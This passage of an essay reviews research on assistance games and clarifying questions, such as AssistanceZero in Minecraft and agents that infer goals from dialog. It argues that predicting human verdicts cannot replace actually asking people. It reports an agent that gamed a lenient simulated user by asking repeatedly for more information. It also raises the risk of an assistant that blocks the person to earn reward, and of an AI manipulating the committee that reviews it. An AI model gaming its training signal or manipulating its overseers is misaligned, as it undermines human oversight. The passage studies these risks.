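In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan. There were more than 10^400 possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier assistance games. With a standard training method, the assistant learned to build almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early on were wrong. Their method trains a neural network to predict both the finished house and the player's next action, then searches for the assistant's best move, much as a chess program does.

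With a simulated player, the new assistant built 26% of the house and cut the player's building actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built 3% and cut them only to 241. Real players rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human. They were impressed that it removed the remaining wrong blocks itself after they had removed one or two.

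These results are good, but the assistant's work is easy to score in Minecraft. A program that knows the target house can check every block during training, but nobody can score a rota that way. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant only for the blocks it placed itself. They warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant might stop the person from building so it could do the work itself.

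Agents based on language models need goals in ordinary language, and these goals change during a conversation. A user might ask for cake ingredients, then say that the cake is for twelve people, and later that it can't contain dairy. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that keeps a readable list of possible goals, which it extends, prunes and ranks as the user talks. In shopping, household and coding tasks with simulated users, at least one version of the agent matched or beat agents without such a list, at a slightly higher cost.

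One of their smaller tests is directly relevant to the dispute between Russell and Yudkowsky. On 30 multiple-choice questions, their ranking method always found the right answer when it was among the candidates. When the system had to generate the candidates itself, it was right only 33% of the time, no better than simpler methods. So a system can rank possible goals well and still fail because the true goal isn't among those it generated.

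*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* treats each conversation as an assistance game and uses the value of information to decide when to ask. In simulated cooking tasks, its agent satisfied 56% to 59% of users' hidden preferences when it had examples of other users to learn from. An agent trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. In a separate question-answering test, users could correct the agent after it answered, and it sensibly asked less. Ordinary reasoning models also asked less at higher reasoning effort, but their answers didn't consistently improve. They seem to have used the extra reasoning to write an answer without considering whether they had understood the question.

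### Could a model replace asking?

Much of this work already uses simulated people. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) explains that training takes so many trial conversations that having a real person in each would be impractical. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) trains assistants on conversations with a simulated user. A judge that knows the user's underlying goal assesses them, so an assistant gains little by merely seeming helpful. But the paper points to a gap between simulated and real users.

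This gap can spoil the training. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), an agent learned to keep asking whether the user had anything to add, because the simulated user responded each time by revealing the next part of its hidden goal. The agent learned to ask useful questions only after the researchers made the simulated user stricter.

Better models of people may fix such problems, but there are arguments against letting a model replace people altogether, however good it is. One is that values change, so even a perfect model of today's values would go out of date. Another is that a value counts as human only if people hold it. If nobody would endorse an AI's decision even after careful thought, the decision doesn't fit human values, no matter how sophisticated the AI's reasoning was. Ma and colleagues also draw on psychological research suggesting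 that people often form their preferences while being asked about them, in which case there may be no finished answer to predict beforehand.

People's answers are an unreliable guide to their values, because the answers depend on the wording of the question and people contradict themselves. The verdicts of a committee that reviews an AI's plans are predictable in principle, as are changes in its members' values. If an AI could predict those verdicts accurately, it could check its plans against its predictions thousands of times a day without the members having to meet. Relying on these predictions might even be safer, because an AI could manipulate a real committee.

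Somebody has to check that the AI's predictions are right, and the obvious way is to ask people. Suppose a committee reviews 100 randomly chosen decisions and agrees with the AI's prediction every time. It could still disagree with about 3% of all the AI's decisions (the upper limit at 95% confidence), and the check is weak evidence about new kinds of decisions or next year's decisions. A good model could therefore greatly reduce how often an AI needs to ask people, but the AI would still need to ask sometimes.

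Besides providing information, people authorize decisions. When they do, their answer matters because they gave it, even if everyone knew what it would be. A perfect forecast of an election doesn't put anyone in office, and a surgeon who is sure that a patient would agree to an operation still has to ask. Kleingeld's condition for using people similarly requires their actual consent, rather than a prediction that they would agree.

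An assistance game takes this into account only if being asked is part of what the person wants. Someone might want a machine to ask before it agrees to an operation for her, but not before it fills in each box of her tax return. A machine that had learned her goals well would ask only about the operation, but one that had learned them badly might stop asking about that too. Designers therefore have good reason to set a fixed rule that the machine must ask about decisions like the operation, whatever it has learned about her goals.
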